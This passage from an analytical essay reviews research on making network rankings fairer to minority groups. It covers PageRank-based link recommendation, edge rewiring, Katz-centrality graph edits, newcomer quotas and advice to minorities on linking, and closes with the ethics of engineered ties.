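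Their data also show that a proportional target may require little change to PageRank. In every network except the political blogs, 21 of the 22, each group's original share of PageRank was within about two percentage points of its share of the nodes. Most of the experiments therefore test how well the methods reach targets far from proportional representation, such as 90% for a group that makes up half of the network. They provide little evidence about correcting the kind of gap that homophily produces at the top of the ranking.

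### What "utility" means here

In all these comparisons, a method does well if its scores, order or weights stay close to those of the original PageRank, so making no change would give a perfect result. This is reasonable for someone who trusts the original and regards fairness as an outside requirement. But if homophily has distorted the original, part of the measured loss isn't real, as with re-ranking. In the growth model, for example, raising the minority's share of the score from 10.4% to 20% counts as a loss.

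The baseline set by the original PageRank also varies between papers. For what appears to be the same collection of political blogs, Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues give the left 33% of the PageRank, Kariotakis and Konar give it 25%, and Wang and colleagues report an almost even split, 48% to 52%. The number of links also differs, so the researchers evidently prepared the data differently. These choices changed the left's share by as much as many of the proposed corrections would.

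A better test would compare the corrected scores with independent evidence of importance, as Fowler and Jeon did when they checked their scores for court decisions against the views of legal experts. None of the three papers does this. For the computer scientists, specialists could compare pairs of authors whose order the correction reversed, without knowing which ranking put which author first.

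## Changing the network itself

Changing a website's network, rather than the list or the score, has lasting effects. A new tie affects every later ranking, whatever the formula, and every later suggestion of whom to connect with. Designers have tried adding ties, swapping them and changing who joins. All of these go further than Wang and colleagues' reweighting, which changes only how much existing ties count.

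### What one new tie is worth under PageRank

Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues (2022), in *Link Recommendations for PageRank Fairness*, worked out exactly how a group's total PageRank changes when one person, *x*, starts to follow another, *y*. With the usual restart probability of 0.15, the change is

$$\text{PageRank of } x \;\times\; \frac{5.67\,(p_y-\bar p)}{d+1-5.67\,(r_y-\bar r)}$$

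Here $p_y$ is the share of time that a walk that always restarts at *y* spends in the group, and $\bar p$ is the average of that share over the *d* people whom *x* already follows. The share of time that *y*'s walk spends at *x* is $r_y$, and $\bar r$ is its average over the same *d* people. The constant 5.67 is 0.85/0.15.

A new tie from *x* therefore raises the group's score most when *x* has a high PageRank and follows few others, because *x* then has a lot of score to pass on and splits it only a few ways. The new tie takes score away from *x*'s existing ties, so it helps only if it leads towards the group more often than they do. It helps a little more if it goes to someone who already follows *x*, because some of the score returns to *x* and is passed on again.

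In the growth model with a 20% minority and *h* = 0.8, a walk from a typical minority member spends 28% of its time in the minority, and a walk from a typical majority member spends about 6%. If a majority member who follows ten others in the majority also follows one minority member, the minority's total PageRank rises by about 12% of that person's PageRank. If every majority member who followed ten people added one minority member, the minority's share of all PageRank would rise from 10.4% to about 19%, close to its 20% share of the population.

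The target's own group matters less than where the target's ties lead. A walk spends 24% of its time in the minority if it starts from a majority member who follows only minority members, but 20% if it starts from a minority member who follows only the majority, so the minority's total ends up higher if *x* follows the first person. The total can even fall when *x* starts following a minority member, if *x*'s existing contacts lead to the minority more often than that member does.

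Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues turned the formula into a recommender that can score every possible new tie from one person with two calculations that each take about as long as PageRank. They tested it on networks of political books, blogs, retweets and computer scientists, adding ten new ties to each of a random tenth of the nodes. The recommender raised the disadvantaged group's share of PageRank, while recommenders based on shared contacts, such as Adamic-Adar, left it almost unchanged.

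The test added every suggested tie, although real users turn many suggestions down. To account for this, the researchers used node2vec to estimate each tie's chance of being accepted, and built a second version that multiplies the gain in fairness by that estimate. The table gives the average estimated chance of acceptance.

| Network | Random suggestions | Ordinary node2vec | Fairness only | Fairness and acceptance |
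|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political books | 43% | 53% | 47% | 49% |
| Political blogs | 35% | 78% | 30% | 68% |
| Computer scientists (women) | 41% | 88% | 43% | 67% |
| Political retweets | 37% | 74% | 54% | 57% |

On the blogs, people would supposedly accept the fairest suggestions less often than random ones. The second version recovers most of that loss and gives up only a little PageRank. But these percentages can't be real acceptance rates. Hardly anybody would accept 40% of suggestions to follow a random stranger, and the second version is scored with the same estimates it used to choose the ties. A trial with real users would be needed to find out how many of the suggested ties people would form.

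### Swapping one tie for another

*Efficient Edge Rewiring Strategies for Enhancing PageRank Fairness* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ties instead of adding them. In each swap, someone stops following one person and starts following another, so the number of ties stays the same. The best swaps change whom a prominent person follows, replacing a tie that leads away from the disadvantaged group with one that leads towards it. In a small example, one swap raises the group's share of PageRank from 13% to 17%.

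The exact method checks every possible swap, makes the best one, then repeats. This guarantees the best next swap but not the best set of 50, because two swaps that each help little alone may work well together. The method is also slow, taking almost 19 hours to make 50 swaps in a network of 16,501 computer scientists.

The fast method estimates the same quantities from random samples of the network and considers only the most promising new contacts. It took 23 seconds on the network of computer scientists and under five minutes on a LinkedIn network of 3.2 million profiles. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on its sampling error, but the bound is too loose to be much use here. With 1,000 samples, it puts the estimate of a person's PageRank within about 0.04 of the true value 95% of the time, while the average PageRank among 16,501 people is 0.00006.

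In practice the fast method did much better than the bound. On the four networks where the exact method could finish, the group's final share of PageRank differed from the exact method's result by less than 2%. This makes the fast method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the error is a percentage of the group's whole share, not of the gain. Women started with 24.9% of the PageRank, so the 0.84% error for them is about 0.2 percentage points, which could be a large part of the gain from 50 swaps among 66,613 ties.

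Both methods beat every alternative tested, but it is less clear whom they helped. Liu and colleagues describe the disadvantaged group in the books network as "lesser-known books", but it has exactly the same size and PageRank share as the group of books that are not left-wing in the earlier study. In the LinkedIn network, the disadvantaged group is profiles with few connections. It has 62.6% of the profiles and 62.5% of the PageRank, so its share was already almost proportional to its size.

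### Moving people across the cut-off

A group can gain PageRank without gaining any of the top places, as the computer scientists showed. Qin, Wong and Oettershagen (2026), in *Fair Top-k Katz Centrality via Graph Design*, therefore aim at the top places directly. They rank people by Katz centrality, which counts all the walks that end at a person and gives less weight to longer ones. Each person's score satisfies

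$$s(a) = 1+\alpha\sum_{v\to a}s(v)$$

where α is a small constant. Followers pass on a fraction of their score without dividing it among the people they follow, so an extra follow costs a follower's other contacts nothing.

The make-up of the top 100 changes only when someone from one group overtakes someone from the other at the cut-off. Suppose α is 0.1, the lowest majority member in the top 100 scores 5.0, and the highest minority member outside it scores 4.7. One new follower with a score a little above 3 would be enough for the minority member to take the majority member's place. Giving the same follower to a minority member with a score of 2, or to one already in third place, would not change the make-up of the top 100.

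Finding the smallest number of new ties is still very hard, because a person who rises also lifts everyone they follow. Qin and colleagues prove this using networks built so that one new follow is enough to raise any minority candidate, but some pairs of candidates follow the same majority members. Raising both candidates in such a pair pushes those majority members above them, so the places go to the majority. The designer therefore needs a large enough set of candidates that contains no such pair. Finding one is the independent set problem, which no known algorithm solves quickly in general.

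If no such set exists, reaching the target in these networks takes many more ties, and the networks can be constructed to make that number as many times larger as the proof requires. A fast algorithm that always came within a fixed multiple of the minimum, whether two or a thousand, could therefore tell the two cases apart and solve the hard problem quickly. No such algorithm exists unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

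This result describes the worst case, and real networks turned out to be much easier. The researchers set a target of 50 of the top 100 places for the protected group. Their heuristic, Blade, finds the lowest-ranked majority member in the top 100 and the two highest-ranked minority members outside it. It works out which of the two needs fewer new followers to overtake that majority member, adds those followers, starting with the highest-scoring people available, and repeats. If the protected group has too many places, the roles are reversed.

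| Network | People | Protected group's places before | Ties added by Blade | Ties added within groups only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs | 1,224 | 48 | 4 | 176 |
| Facebook, Johns Hopkins | 5,180 | 44 | 87 | 2,006 |
| Political retweets | 18,470 | 34 | 190 | 2,626 |
| Deezer, a music service | 28,281 | 26 | 191 | 1,752 |
| Facebook, Penn | 41,554 | 20 | 4,337 | 16,388 (reached 45) |
| Pokec, a social network | 1,632,803 | 38 | 737 | 3,145 |

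Blade reached the target in all six networks and never added more than 0.4% to the number of ties. The number of ties it added per place varied widely, from two on the blogs to about 145 at Penn. Allowing only ties between friends of friends raised the total number of added ties from 5,546 to 5,601, so the method doesn't depend on introducing complete strangers.

Qin and colleagues also tried adding ties that raised the protected group's share of the total Katz score. At Penn, adding 129,337 ties gained the group two places, but on the blogs the group lost two. The method chose ties largely at random, so choosing them more carefully might work better, but the result matches what happened when the target was a share of total PageRank.

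The smaller groups in these networks made up 38% to 49% of the people, so the experiments don't show how many ties Blade would need for a minority of 10% or 20%. The number of ties also depends on α. Giving long walks more weight cut the number from 301 to as few as 15 on Pokec but raised it from 4 to 128 on the blogs.

### Quotas and the head start of earlier members

The other way to change a network is to change who joins it. In *Improving the visibility of minorities through network growth interventions*, Neuhäuser, Karimi and colleagues (2022) simulated a network that first grows under the old conditions and then under new ones. They compared how quotas for newcomers and changes in how the groups link affect rankings by degree. If the network was strongly homophilous to begin with, even a 90% quota did not bring a minority up to its proportional share of the top ranks, according to *Quotas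 alone will not solve the problem*, an account by the Complexity Science Hub, where some of them work.

The growth equations show why. In one example, a network with a 20% minority and *h* = 0.8 doubles in size after the rules for newcomers change.

| Change for newcomers | Minority's share of people | Minority's share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% |
| Half of them belong to the minority | 35% | 9% |
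| 90% of them belong to the minority | 55% | 17% |
| Majority newcomers have no preference between groups | 20% | 8% |
| Half belong to the minority, and majority newcomers have no preference | 35% | 12% |

A person needs about ten times as many ties as a newcomer starts with to be in the top 1%. Nobody who joined after the quota began has had time to collect more than about twice the starting number, so everyone in the top 1% joined before it. The quota helps the minority members among them, because new minority members prefer to link to their own group. But the minority's share of the population rises about as fast as its share of the top places. With a 50% quota, the minority still has only a quarter of the top places that would match its share of the population.

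Under the 50% quota, the minority's position improves slowly as the network grows. By the time the network has grown tenfold, the minority makes up 47% of the people but about 20% of the top 1%, which still consists of people who joined before the quota. These figures leave out chance, which would let a few newcomers into the top 1%. Quotas do have some effect, since the 90% quota more than triples the minority's places, but it can't quickly replace the people who are already at the top.

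According to Complexity Science Hub, the study's main question was why women have become more numerous in universities and companies over the past century but still don't reach the top positions in their networks. This can happen even under a quota of equal numbers. If a field that is 5% women starts admitting equal numbers of women and men, women will make up 27.5% of it when it has doubled in size. But if the 100 best-connected people all joined before the quota, they still come from a group that was 95% men.

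Fariba Karimi told Complexity Science Hub that a very moderate quota would be "extremely useful" if powerful people also brought minority members into their networks. In the table, the combination does give the minority more top places than the 50% quota alone, but the improvement is modest, from 9% to 12%, at least by the time the network has doubled.

If newcomers have no preference between the groups, the ranking changes surprisingly little. The minority makes up only 6% of the top 1% after the network doubles, because existing members gain ties at the same rate whichever group they belong to. For the ranking to change more, newcomers have to favour the people who were held back.

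Sun and Karimi, in *Emergence of group size disparity in growing networks with adoption*, add that group sizes also depend on ties. In their model, existing groups take in new members according to the groups' preferences, so biased hiring can slow a group's growth for a long time. A quota acts directly on how groups take in members.

### Should the minority link differently?

Espín-Noboa and colleagues draw advice for minorities from their simulations of PageRank and Who-to-Follow. If the majority prefers its own members, the minority should prefer its own even more strongly. If the majority is roughly indifferent, minority members can link to whomever they like. They can also gain visibility by creating more ties than the majority does.

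Karimi and colleagues' equations support the advice about preferring one's own group. With *h* = 0.8 in both groups, a 20% minority has 16% of all ties. Its share rises to 19% if the minority's own *h* increases to 0.9, and to almost 23% if its members link only to one another.

However, this depends on how ties form. In the growth model, newcomers have a fixed number of ties to give, so a tie withheld from the majority goes to somebody in the minority. In Oliveira and colleagues' model, that tie may never form, which creates the homophily trap for small minorities. The same advice could therefore help authors choosing whom to cite but harm people choosing whom to talk to at a conference. Adding ties only within groups can also be inefficient. Qin and colleagues needed between four and 44 times as many ties this way as Blade did to reach the target.

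Creating more ties isn't certain to help the group under PageRank either, because someone who follows twice as many people passes half as much score to each. The extra follows help mainly by making the group's members look more popular, which attracts more followers if people pay attention to popularity.

This advice gives the work to the people who are already at a disadvantage. In the growth model, the minority has to redirect about 24 of every 100 ties that its newcomers form to raise its share of ties from 16% to 19% by itself. The majority could produce the same result by redirecting about 6 of every 100, because it is four times as large. The minority's newcomers would also give up many of their contacts with the majority, where most of the information and jobs may be.

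Espín-Noboa and colleagues recognise some of these limits. They expect their strategies to suit citation and collaboration networks, but perhaps not others. In those, they think recommenders would have to help people find the useful ties. They also identify the majority's homophily as the main cause of the gap, so it is odd to start by changing the minority's.

The physicist Francesca Ferlaino also complained, in a discussion published by the Austrian Academy of Sciences, that efforts in European physics often target women alone "without engaging men". She said the number of women hasn't changed significantly. Karimi would give more of the work to institutions and senior people. She told Complexity Science Hub that leaders should learn to bring people from different backgrounds into important positions, and that some regulation is needed. According to TU Graz, she also suggested that universities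 reward diverse teams, with financial support, hiring goals and help with child care.

The majority's behaviour is still hard to change. A minority can act without anyone's permission, which is probably the best argument for the advice. But the advice is a way to cope with the ranking, which still measures group size if members of one group can rise in it only by choosing their contacts strategically.

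### Is an engineered tie still an endorsement?

Kleinberg counted links because each one records somebody's judgment. A tie that exists because an algorithm selected it to balance the top 100 doesn't obviously record anyone's judgment. If enough ties are like this, the ranking will be balanced, but nobody will have a reason to consult it.

The objection is weaker when people are free to refuse. Platforms' suggestions already produce a large share of ties, and they favour people for reasons that have little to do with merit, such as having many friends of friends. A user who sees a fairer suggestion, looks at the profile and decides to follow has exercised as much judgment as any other user. Similarly, if a university pays for a joint project and two researchers write a good paper together, their co-authorship is real no matter who introduced them.

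Swaps are harder to defend, because somebody loses a tie. Liu and colleagues point out that a recommender usually shows each user a fixed number of items, so replacing one suggestion with another is routine. But replacing a friendship or a follow would override the choice of the person who made it and take a friend or follower from someone who had done nothing wrong.

Espín-Noboa and colleagues also mention creating synthetic ties just before the ranking, much as engineers add artificial examples to unbalanced training data. Nobody would have to follow anyone, but the ties would only adjust the score, since they don't represent real endorsements. A website that wanted this adjustment would do better to make it openly.

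Blade always looks for the highest-scoring followers it can find, so in practice the same few stars would have to follow one person after another, each chosen for being just below the cut-off. The people they lifted would already be among the best-connected members of their group, and a minority member in the middle of the ranking would not benefit. People who noticed the pattern might also stop taking the stars' follows seriously.

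People with worse motives can use the same mathematics. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues cite earlier work that found a web page can best raise its own PageRank by linking to only one page, the one that leads back to it soonest. Search engines treat schemes like this as manipulation. A platform that creates ties for fairness needs some way to distinguish them from ties among users who have agreed to promote one another.

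Qin and colleagues would limit edits to ties that make sense in the setting and that the people involved have consented to. They also want affected people to have a say in the target, and advise against relying on the method alone for high-stakes decisions. Their main experiments allowed any missing tie to be added, and the friend-of-friend restriction is only a rough substitute for consent. They did not test how many ties Blade would need if half of the stars declined.
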